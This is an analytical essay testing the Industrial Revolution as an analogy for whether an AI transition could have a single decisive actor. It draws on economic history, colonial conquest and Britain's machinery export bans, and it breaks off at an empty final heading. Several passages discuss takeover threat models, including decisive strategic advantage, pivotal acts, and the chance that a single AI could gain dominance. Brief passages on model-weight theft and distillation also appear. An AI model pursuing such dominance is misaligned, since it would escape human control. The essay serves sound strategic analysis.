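# The Industrial Revolution as an analogy for an AI transition with no decisive actor

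## The argument and the terms it uses

The Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanized, coal-powered production that began in Britain about 1760 and spread abroad during the nineteenth century. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often treat it as the closest precedent for what advanced AI may do to the world. No state, firm or person ran the Industrial Revolution or could have, and some of these writers conclude that if AI arrives in the same way, nobody will be able to run that transition either. In that case, they argue, plans that depend on one party taking charge at the critical moment would be mistaken.

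The Industrial Revolution was slow by later standards. Broadberry (2024) estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British output per head grew 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Even at the later rate, output per head takes about 145 years to double. Britain pulled ahead more because its economy seldom shrank than because it grew quickly. Other countries had begun to copy Britain by the late nineteenth century, and by the start of the twentieth the United States had the highest income per head.

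Electrification came next, and the same writers often cite it too. The world's first large central power station was running at Pearl Street in New York by 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the American electric era from 1894, when the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up and electricity supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Adoption did not level off until about 1929, when nearly 70% of American homes were connected.

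### The terms

A decisive actor is a single party (a state, a firm, a small group or an AI system) able to settle the outcome of a transition by its own choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a narrower term, decisive strategic advantage, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, in technology and otherwise, that is sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A party can have this advantage without using it.

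Historical examples of a decisive actor are hard to establish. In an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), one reader proposed the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. The reader argued that it might have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities and kept building bombs while the Soviet Union was weakened. Another reader doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The United States never tried, but that does not count against the example.

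A pivotal act is one deliberate action by one party that ends the period of acute danger from AI. In the stock example, a developer uses its own AI to destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, prefers a pivotal process, a series of steps by many parties that together end the danger. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes both ways of reaching the same outcome, an "AI immune system" that includes emitters of electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions.

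A pivotal act requires an actor strong enough to carry it out over everyone else's objections. If the AI transition will never include such an actor, anyone who wants to end the danger has to work through a process, however hard that is to coordinate. This implication accounts for much of the practical interest in the Industrial Revolution comparison.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. Most of the later debate instead uses a test proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling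 means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. World output currently takes something like 25 years to double, so even the "slow" path would be far outside anything in the economic record.

The word is therefore misleading, because a takeoff that passes Christiano's test might well be moderate on Bostrom's timescale. For example, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. That is gradual, in that there is no sudden jump, but it is also very quick. "Continuous" better describes what Christiano and Davidson have in mind.

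The last term comes from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, defined a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that can be improved over a long period, and that makes research in the industries using it more productive. Electricity meets all three conditions. It reached every branch of American manufacturing, its price relative to other consumer prices fell about tenfold over the twentieth century, and it gave inventors a reason to design household appliances. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, call electricity the prototypical general-purpose technology. They argue that such technologies change warfare broadly but late, and partly by making the wider economy more productive. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, is a narrow invention with an immediate military use. Ding and Dafoe also argue that militaries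 with a strong industrial base in a general-purpose technology gain more from it than others do.

### Where the comparison came from

The economist Robin Hanson gave the analogy an influential form in 2008. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, presents human-level machine intelligence as the likely successor to farming and industry, the two inventions that had each multiplied the rate of economic growth. Hanson expected a broad transition for economic reasons. He argued that a large improvement to one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only a little, and that most small gains come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories, so only something that affects nearly all work can shift the growth of a whole economy. He mentioned that one machine might redesign itself within a week, unnoticed, and take over the world, but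 thought this unlikely any time soon.

Yudkowsky disagreed, and the two debated the matter that year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson's view this way: gears lead to the steam engine, which leads to the railway. In this view, the world is different decades later, but nobody can name the moment when industrialization happened.

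In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano took over the gradualist side without relying on Hanson's forecast that the first human-level machines would be copies of human brains. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still transform the economy and give its users nearly the same military power. If both claims hold, the first extremely capable AI will arrive in a world that somewhat weaker systems have already changed, and its owner will face rivals who have those systems. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

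A year later, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported hearing Christiano say that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster." Taken literally, this means the transition would last between thirteen months and eleven years, if the Industrial Revolution lasted 110 years, from 1760 to 1870. Later texts use the phrase almost as a definition. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* uses it to say what "soft takeoff" means, and an AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses it to explain slow takeoff.

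Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, also summarized what others inferred from the comparison, in order to dispute it. People had told him that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that one project could hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expected growth to be spread over many projects and factions, which would trade technology and steal it from one another. The leader's competitors would be only slightly weaker and would form coalitions against it. This is the fullest short statement of the view, but it is an opponent's paraphrase of several conversations, so any one defender may not hold every part of it.

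Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more recent version of the argument in their own voice in *The Manhattan Trap*. Citing Ding and Dafoe, they write that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading state "would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage", because other states could probably keep rough parity by developing and adopting AI themselves. The claim is a hedged aside in a paper mostly about the opposite case, a race to build an AI so capable that the winner could overpower everyone.

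Garfinkel (2023) distinguishes two historical comparisons in *The impact of artificial intelligence*. AI is already beginning to look like a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, and such technologies usually transform societies gradually and unevenly. If AI goes on to replace human labour in most fields, its closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the prehistoric adoption of farming. Someone can accept the first comparison and still think the second is premature.

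Many people hold the opposite view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine, the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. The paper contrasts this with other positions, including a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much human work without any one actor prevailing. The Industrial Revolution argument also concludes that no one actor will prevail, but it does not depend on such a modest forecast. Christiano expects growth far beyond what the replacement doctrine allows for.

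### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. During industrialization, no single party could take control of the whole transition.
2. Five features of the period were the causes. Knowledge of the new techniques spread, people adopted them slowly, many parties held the necessary inputs, rivals stayed close behind the leader, and the machines were tools.
3. The transition to advanced AI will share these causes.
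4. So the AI transition will have no decisive actor.

Each cause blocks a different route to control. Where knowledge spreads, an inventor cannot keep exclusive use of an invention for long. Where adoption is slow, even the owner of a well-kept secret must rebuild factories and retrain workers before benefiting from it, and rivals can use those years to respond. A party that holds only some of the coal and iron cannot stop others from building engines. When the leader's lead time (how long the second-placed party would need to reach what the leader has now) is short, a coalition of the others can outweigh the leader. Tools also need people to work them, so the owner of a thousand looms still depends on the weavers, and the looms cannot become a party that seeks control themselves.

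The conclusion depends on these causes carrying over to AI, and a general resemblance between the two transitions is not enough to support it. Suppose AI raises output in every trade, throws people out of work, creates new occupations and takes forty years to do it, much as industrialization did, but one firm owns every plant able to make the chips. Despite the resemblance, that firm could dictate terms to everybody. Now suppose AI remakes the economy in five years, while dozens of governments have the designs, the chips and systems nearly as good as the best. This transition would have little in common with industrialization, yet no government could easily take control.

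The standard term "transformative AI" obscures the difference between how large a transition is and who controls it. Katzke and Futerman define it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition compares only size, so a person can fully accept it without having a view on who will own the chips.

The bare argument also leaves open how many of the five causes must be present in the AI transition. If any one of them was enough to keep power divided, the conclusion would hold even if AI lacked the other four, but if all five were needed, it would not follow if even one were missing. The causes are also not independent. Rivals stayed close to the leader partly because knowledge reached them, so if AI developers kept their secrets, two of the causes would probably be missing. Even if the argument failed for this reason, that would not show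 that there will be a decisive actor.

Someone can accept a slow takeoff without accepting the last step of the argument. Christiano's 2018 essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large team. This contrast combines how smooth progress is with how many parties share in it, but the two can vary independently. The doubling test measures only smoothness. World output could double in four years, and then in one, with a single company responsible for most of the increase.

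The Astral Codex Ten essay makes the same leap when it says that a slow takeoff leaves "no real locus of control", though it makes an exception for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest corporations. Katzke and Futerman are more careful. They allow that gradual improvement could still give one state a decisive military advantage if nobody interfered with its project, but they consider this unlikely. Kokotajlo fully accepts Christiano's slogan but still sees at least a 30% chance that a single AI project (or a single AI) could gain a decisive strategic advantage, arguing that a lead of a given length is worth more when everything moves faster.

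## Three meanings of "no decisive actor", tested on the nineteenth century

The argument starts from the claim that no single party could take control of industrialization. This can mean that no state or firm could dominate all the others, that there was never a short period in which one act could have settled the outcome, or that no group gained lasting control over other people. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, several evenly matched powers can together subjugate everyone else, and a single summer can decide a war during a change that takes a century.

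People usually offer the comparison with industrialization as reassurance about AI, but it is much less reassuring if only the version about capability is true, because a world with no dominant power can still be very bad for most people in it.

### Britain's lead over its rivals

For most of the century, Britain is the only serious candidate for a dominant power, and its case is strongest in the new industries. By the 1850s, British factories made about two-thirds of the world's output in what the economic historian Paul Bairoch called "new technology industries" (cited in Harley 2013, *British and European Industrialization*). Britain's lead was much smaller across manufacturing as a whole, which included hand-spun and hand-woven cloth. The table gives Bairoch's estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing, as reprinted in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global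 Divide*.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

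Britain's share peaked in 1880 at just under 23%. Even then France, Germany and Russia together made slightly more, and the United States made another 15%.

Britain's share of total output, including farming and services, was smaller still. The figures in Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals* imply that Britain produced 2.9% of world output in 1700, 5.2% in 1820, 9.1% in 1870 and 8.3% in 1913. In 1870 the United States had nearly the same share as Britain, at 8.9%, and China had a much larger one, at 17%. These numbers are rough. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison warns that estimates for the years before 1820 involve more conjecture, and he rejects Bairoch's view of how Asia compared with Europe. But neither Maddison's estimates nor Bairoch's put Britain's share as high as a quarter.

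Shares of output are a poor guide to power, though. By Maddison's figures, China's economy was more than six times the size of Britain's in 1820, yet China lost a war to Britain about twenty years later. A country with a modest share of world output can still have an overwhelming military advantage if it leads in the industries that supply its forces. Britain's two-thirds share of the new industries therefore fits less well with the absence of a dominant power than its 9% share of world output does.

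Part of the explanation is that Britain's advantage lay mostly at sea, and a fleet that could blockade Hamburg or Marseille could not occupy Berlin or Paris. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, left four great powers balanced against one another on the European mainland. Britain took colonies, which supplied raw materials, bought its goods and gave it naval bases along the sea lanes, according to the Mariners' Museum's *The Congress of Vienna and British Offshore Balancing Strategy* (2024).

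The historical evidence is mixed on whether the other powers would have combined against Britain if it had tried for more, as the gradualists whom Kokotajlo paraphrased would expect. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied alliances over the last five centuries and found that states often combined against a power that threatened to dominate the European mainland, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power in the global maritime system became more concentrated, the coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

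One reason Britain never dominated the other industrial powers may be that it seldom tried. The British case is therefore weaker evidence for the argument than a failed attempt would be. It also suggests that a leading AI developer might not face a hostile coalition if it mainly wanted customers and offered other countries access to its systems.

Britain's industrial lead was also longer than the argument assumes. Bairoch's index of industrialization per head, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, sets Britain's level in 1900 at 100. In 1860 Britain stood at 64, Belgium at 28, the United States at 21, France at 20 and Germany at 15. If each country's index rose in a straight line between the dates in the table, the United States reached Britain's 1860 level in about 1897, Belgium in about 1903 and Germany in about 1905. On that estimate, Britain's lead in 1860 was nearly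 forty years.

One of the five causes in the argument is that rivals stayed close behind the leader, and by this measure they did not. The premise may still be right about military strength. Britain had far more industry than its neighbours, but its factories were not much more efficient. Harley cites estimates that put output per worker in French industry 10–40% above the British level in the first half of the century. He thinks these may overstate French productivity, but concludes that Britain had little or no lead in output per worker. Output per worker in German manufacturing was 93% of the British level in 1871. If French and German workshops were about as productive as British ones, they could probably make comparable guns, and France, Prussia and Russia all had large armies to use them.

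By 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain on Bairoch's index, at 126 to 115. Germany had reached 85, but France only 59. Neither James Watt's steam engine patent nor Britain's bans on exporting machinery had permanently stopped these countries from developing their own industry. Jeffrey Ding and Broadberry explain Britain's loss of first place differently, but in neither account did anyone have to defeat it. Ding, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), attributes America's rise to how widely its industries adopted machine tools rather than to science, in which Britain, France and Germany were all more advanced. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and Germany trained plenty but did not connect them well with industry. Broadberry puts less weight on manufacturing and finds that the United States and Germany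 overtook Britain mainly because they moved workers out of agriculture and improved their services.

### Slow growth and a short war

It is hard to name any act between 1760 and 1870 that would have put one party in charge of industrialization. The best statistical support for this comes from economic historians Nick Crafts and C. Knick Harley, who in the 1980s sharply lowered estimates of British growth.

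Harley's 2013 chapter explains what was wrong with the older figures. The standard index of industrial production left out many industries. This amounted to assuming that these industries, together about as large as cotton textiles, had grown as fast as cotton did after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769. Crafts re-examined the standard estimates of national income, including their correction for price changes, and also found that growth between 1770 and 1840 had been substantially slower than they had shown. Britain must therefore already have been richer in the eighteenth century than historians had thought, and its later wealth must have owed less to the famous inventions.

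On the Crafts–Harley view, productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by only 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1850, according to a review by Mark Koyama that DeLong reposted as *Nick Crafts's "Forging Ahead, Falling Behind & Fighting Back"*. That is less than 40% over eighty years. Most workers stayed in traditional trades, and the benefits of steam did not spread fully through the economy until the second half of the nineteenth century.

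A process this gradual offers few points at which one party could have seized or stopped it. Harley also argues that the inventions came out of conditions particular to Britain, where high wages and cheap coal gave manufacturers good reason to look for machines that saved labour by burning fuel. If that is right, the loss of any one inventor would probably have delayed mechanization without preventing it.

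However, parts of an economy can change suddenly even when the whole grows slowly. By the early 1800s Arkwright's machine had made coarse cotton yarn about two-thirds cheaper than around 1750, while average incomes barely changed. Military power can change just as abruptly, and a few ships are enough to fight a war.

The First Opium War is the hard case for the view that industrialization had no decisive moments. It began in November 1839, after China's Qing dynasty tried to suppress the opium trade of British merchants. MIT Visualizing Cultures describes the war phase by phase. The first British fleet arrived in June 1840 with 16 warships, four armed steamers and about 4,000 fighting men. The *Nemesis*, a 660-ton iron steamer from Liverpool, joined it that November. The ship drew only six feet of water when fully loaded, so it could enter shallow rivers. It could also move against the wind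 and tow the big sailing warships to within range of coastal forts. The East India Company, a private firm, owned the *Nemesis* and also operated all but one of the iron steamers that followed.

The fighting was one-sided. On 7 January 1841 the British captured the two forts guarding the approach to Canton in about an hour, with 38 men wounded. An estimated 500 or more Chinese died. A report to the British government in 1847 put British combat losses in the whole war at 69 killed and 451 wounded, and Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. Disease was far more dangerous to the British than the Qing army, and 448 of their men died in hospital in less than six months of 1840.

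Steam was only part of Britain's advantage in the war. In the first naval battle, a year before the *Nemesis* reached China, two British sailing ships fought 29 Chinese vessels and had one sailor wounded. British gunnery was already far superior, and the steamers mainly extended Britain's reach.

No single battle settled the war either. After the battle of January 1841, negotiators agreed on terms that would have given Britain Hong Kong and six million dollars, but both governments rejected them. The British then took several more cities. In July 1842 they captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and the Qing accepted a treaty the next month.

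All this took less than three years, whereas the Industrial Revolution is usually said to have taken about 110. The treaty was the first of the "unequal treaties", which Britain and other Western powers extended and kept in force until the Second World War. The war did not decide which countries would industrialize or which would lead, so industrialization as a whole still had no decisive moment. But the war was close to a decisive moment for China's place in the new order, and the Qing court had little time to see it coming. In November 1839 the official in charge at Canton had reported the first lost battle to the emperor as a victory.

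### Control over colonized societies

The claim that no group gained lasting control over others is false. Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914, according to an estimate by the historian D. K. Fieldhouse that Headrick quotes in *Imperialism and Technology*. Publishers Weekly's review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* describes the 1914 figure as land under Europeans "or their descendants", so it includes independent countries such as the United States. But the Sioux and the Mapuche had no more say in who ruled them than subjects of the British Empire did. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, quoted in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), says that by 1914 only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had really escaped becoming European colonies.

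In Headrick's account, industry played a large part in the later conquests. By the early nineteenth century European expansion was close to its limits. The British had lost a war in Afghanistan, the French were finding Algeria very costly to conquer, and disease kept Europeans out of most of Africa. Then steamboats opened the rivers to them, quinine protected them against malaria, and new rifles made conquest cheap and quick. Britain's conquest of India does not fit this pattern, since Headrick attributes it to better tactics and organization rather than better weapons.

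Industrial arms gave several European states control over Africa but gave none of them control over the others, partly because a weapon's effect on the balance of power depends heavily on who else has it. Horowitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the machine gun. It favoured the attacker when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped to produce the stalemate of the First World War.

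The rivalry between the industrial powers did not protect anyone else, and it may have made things worse. Headrick argues that competition among Western states drove both their technical progress and their imperialism. In China, the other powers responded to Britain's treaty by demanding similar privileges. The argument about AI treats rivals who keep pace with the leader as a safeguard. Keeping pace may protect the rivals themselves, but a country with no advanced AI of its own could face several strong parties instead of one, all wanting the same things from it.

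Incomes also moved far apart, in what historians call the Great Divergence. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) reports that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950, and attributes the gap to rapid industrialization. Maddison's figures imply that Britain's total output grew about sixfold between 1820 and 1913, while China's grew by about 6%. China and India appear to have lost industry outright. Between 1750 and 1913, Bairoch's index fell from 8 to 3 for China and from 7 to 2 for India.

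The gap in income is relevant because it let one side pay for fleets and garrisons that the other could not match. But an income gap is not the same as control, since factory-made cloth could have ruined hand spinners in India even if no European had ever governed there.

Colonial conquest does not refute the claim about capability, because "Europeans" were never a single actor. They were rival states, and none of them had a plan for the world. But Algerians in the 1840s were fighting only France, and the balance between France and Britain gave them no say in what happened to their country. For most Algerians, the outcome that mattered was what became of Algeria. France was able to settle that by its own choice, so for them it was a decisive actor.

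In many places the control outlasted several generations of the people who lived under it, but it was not permanent. Headrick writes that power over people, unlike power over nature, "is often ephemeral". By about 1900 colonized peoples were acquiring modern weapons and learning to use them, and after 1945 insurgents defeated France, the Soviet Union and the United States, all of which had command of the air. Japan copied Western technology early enough to stay independent, although it made only 2.4% of the world's manufactures in 1900. Egypt had tried the same thing early in the nineteenth century and failed.

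The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, asks whether AI will lead to a second Great Divergence and says the administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". The paper evidently does not take the Industrial Revolution as a sign that nobody can get far ahead.

### A balance older than the factories

On this evidence, the claim that no party could dominate all the rest is true of the industrial powers. The claim that no single act could settle the outcome is true of industrialization as a whole but doubtful for particular countries. The claim that nobody gained lasting control over others is false. The argument about AI depends only on the claims about capability and timing, so it still holds, but it does not cover what happens to countries or people who start out weak.

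The claim that holds up best also leaves open whether industrialization kept power divided among the European states or whether power was already divided among them.

Most of the evidence points to an older division. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that Europeans already dominated the technology of gunpowder weapons by the eighteenth century, although the weapons came from China. He attributes this to a winner-take-all tournament among European rulers, which drove them to develop the technology further than anyone else did. The Publishers Weekly review calls his answer "not fully satisfying", but the dates support at least part of it. Europeans held 35% of the world's land in 1800, when Britain stood at 16 on Bairoch's index and no other country was above 10. Few of the great powers that met at Vienna in 1815 had many steam engines, but they had been fighting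 and balancing one another for generations.

This balance survived industrialization, including a British lead of nearly forty years, which supports the argument. Industrialization did shift power within it, first towards Britain and then towards Germany and the United States. Between Europe and Africa, where there was no balance to begin with, the same technology led to conquest. The two cases also differed in disease, geography and military organization, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of technology. Still, the simplest reading is that industrial technology tended to preserve an existing division of power and to widen existing gaps.

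If so, the analogy rests on an unstated assumption that AI will arrive among several parties that can already check one another. That may be true of the United States and China, but it is less obviously true of either of them and a country such as Kenya, or of an AI company and its users. Horowitz, who was writing only about narrow AI, thought that military uses might spread quickly if they stayed close to commercial ones, much as steel and chemicals did in the late nineteenth century. He also thought that if only the richest companies and countries could afford the computing power, AI could add to the power of those that were already strong.

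## How industrial knowledge spread, and whether AI knowledge spreads as easily

A balance of power among states lasts only while no member can keep a decisive technology to itself. The argument that an AI transition would have no decisive actor assumes that nobody can, because knowledge spreads. Britain's experience is a good test of that assumption, since its governments spent more than a century trying to stop technical knowledge from leaving the country.

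### Britain's bans

Historians usually date Britain's main law against the emigration of skilled workers to 1719. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, lists it under 1718, presumably because acts then took effect from the first day of the parliamentary session. Most bans on exporting machinery came later. Jeremy's list of textile statutes begins in 1695, but most date from 1774 to 1786, when the new spinning machines were coming into use. Acts of 1785 and 1786 covered the metal trades, and the 1786 act added equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. The bans also covered machine parts, models and plans, according to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept a ban on exporting some machinery until 1843.

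Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which played a major part in coordinating the policy. He concluded that the policy became more contradictory over time and that officials could not enforce it, however ingenious they were. The rules in force by 1841 support his conclusion. Mark Philips, a member of Parliament for Manchester, described them in a parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*. Skilled workers could go where they liked, and anyone could export steam engines and most machine tools. Exporting machines that prepared cotton or wool for spinning required a licence, and exporting the machines that did the final spinning remained illegal. A foreign buyer could therefore import much of a mill's equipment legally and had to smuggle only the rest.

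According to a pamphlet by the machine-makers, which Philips read out, smugglers charged a premium of 25% for all the machinery of a cotton mill and 40–50% for bulky machines. The machine-makers wanted the ban lifted, so they had reason to exaggerate how useless it was. But The Spectator reported in June 1841 that manufacturers who wanted to keep the ban also admitted that machinery of every kind left the country easily. They thought an effective law would have to cover all hardware, and even iron and steel. If the pamphlet's figure is roughly right, the ban worked like a 25% tax on the machinery foreign mill-owners bought, but did not keep the technology from them.

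According to Hansard, the Commons heard in 1825 that customs officers had trouble telling banned machines from permitted ones. Philips described an exporter who shipped 500 "spiral cutters", which trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, by declaring them as chaff cutters. When the Board of Trade refused another man a licence, he told the official that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

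Legal exports of machine tools may have undermined the policy more than smuggling did. With British tools, foreign workshops could build the banned machines themselves, and Philips said some already did so more cheaply than smugglers could deliver them. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, argues that technical knowledge was moving from individual craftsmen into teams and then into machine tools, and that British policy did not keep up.

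### Two emigrants and a patent

Samuel Slater started work at ten in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's cotton-spinning machine, and by 21 he knew the whole process. It was illegal to export the designs, so he memorized them and sailed for New York in 1789. That August, a Rhode Island firm had acquired a 32-spindle frame of Arkwright's type but could not get it to work. Slater offered to help, decided the frame was useless as it stood, and built new machinery with local ironworkers. The machinery was running by 1791, about 22 years after Arkwright's patent. By 1810 the United States had some 50 cotton-yarn mills.

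The Rhode Island firm already had a machine but nobody who knew how to make it work. The laws on emigration therefore mattered at least as much as the laws on exports. They were also harder to enforce, because customs officers had no way to inspect what an emigrant knew.

William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was on his way to the Low Countries when he offered the British government his return in exchange for a pension. He waited in Hamburg for six months and heard nothing. In 1799 he began building machines for spinning and carding wool at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. In 1807 he and his sons set up a machine factory in Liège, which eventually exported half its machines to France.

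Foreign governments were eager to help such people. Prussia invited Cockerill's sons to set up a woollen factory in Berlin after Waterloo, and the king of the Netherlands became joint owner of their ironworks and machine factory at Seraing, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry. The Seraing works employed 3,000 people by 1840. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France had earlier kept recruiting British workers and obtaining British machines despite the act of 1719.

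The export ban also gave British machine-makers a reason to leave. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker argued that letting artisans leave but not their machines encouraged the country's most useful machinists to emigrate. Another member, also recorded in Hansard, complained that a firm could not fill foreign orders worth £20,000 while skilled men left to build the same machines abroad.

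James Watt's 1769 patent on the separate condenser was the closest this period came to one firm controlling a core technology. The device condensed steam outside the main cylinder, which could then stay hot, so the engine burned much less coal. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton typically charged users a third of the value of the coal saved, and in the 1790s they won lawsuits against Edward Bull and Jonathan Hornblower, who had built rival engines with condensers.

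Boulton and Watt could not stop anyone from building the older Newcomen engine, which accounted for most of the steam engines built in eighteenth-century Britain. They also had no control over the water power that drove Arkwright's early mills. Watt even had to work around James Pickard's patent on using a crank to turn a steam engine's motion into rotation.

Scholars disagree about how much James Watt's patent on the separate condenser held back steam power. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that it delayed progress, since fuel efficiency changed little while the patent was in force and improved rapidly some years after it lapsed. George Selgin and John Turner reply that the most important later advance, high-pressure steam, did not need a condenser, so the patent could not have blocked it. They argue that the real obstacles were the danger of explosions and the difficulty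 of making strong boilers. Even if Boldrin and Levine are right, Boulton and Watt delayed improvements to one kind of engine for a few decades but came nowhere near controlling industrialization.

### Why the knowledge got out

Industrial knowledge spread from Britain because skilled people could carry it, foreign mechanics could take machines apart, and machine-makers earned more by selling abroad than by keeping their designs at home. Copyists also had plenty of time, since 22 years passed between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill. Many apprentices learned the trade in that period, and only one had to emigrate for the knowledge to spread.

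But access to the knowledge did not make other countries Britain's equals. In 1860, 17 years after Parliament lifted the last ban, Britain's rivals could legally buy any British machine and hire any British mechanic, yet Britain was still nearly forty years ahead on Bairoch's index of industry per head. Something other than secrecy must have been holding them back. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* similarly concludes that, between 1770 and 1820, what entrepreneurs in the Philadelphia region adopted and when depended on markets and technical constraints as well as on efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

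The history therefore supports the claim that a leader cannot keep a technology to itself forever, but not the stronger claim that rivals will catch up quickly once they have the knowledge.

### How AI knowledge travels

AI researchers have traditionally published their methods, and even a product announcement can reveal a lot. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question. The announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A competitor who knows that an approach works can stop spending money on the alternatives.

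The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the first proprietary model with the same score. That is about one-sixtieth of the gap between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill. These are only two cases, but the ratio falls within Christiano's range of "10x-100x faster".

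Staff who change employers are Slater's closest counterparts today. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid people from joining a rival. Experienced researchers know which training methods failed as well as which ones worked, and published papers rarely include the failures. It is hard to measure how much knowledge spreads this way. Kokotajlo argues that AI progress depends heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face. If so, a laboratory has fewer people who could pass on its knowledge than Britain had, but it loses more when one of them leaves.

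A rival can also buy access to a better AI model, collect enough of its answers, and use them to train another model to answer in a similar way. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. The nineteenth century has no good parallel, since Lancashire could sell yarn all over the world without teaching its customers to spin. AI developers can make copying harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but they cannot fully prevent it while they sell access.

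Theft may be the quickest way for AI knowledge to spread. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which fit in a set of files. Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet in 2023, about a week after the company began offering it to approved researchers. The leading laboratories presumably guard their best models much more carefully. But anyone who stole the weights and had enough chips to run them could use the model immediately. They would not need someone like Slater, whose help the Rhode Island firm needed even though it already had a machine.

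Someone who stole a model's weights would still not know how to train the next model. The same is true of people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at 16 notable open releases and finds that none came with full information about the training data, so people who download these models can run and adapt them but cannot rebuild them from scratch. An open release therefore spreads a model's capabilities faster than the ability to make a better one.

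### The gap between open and closed models

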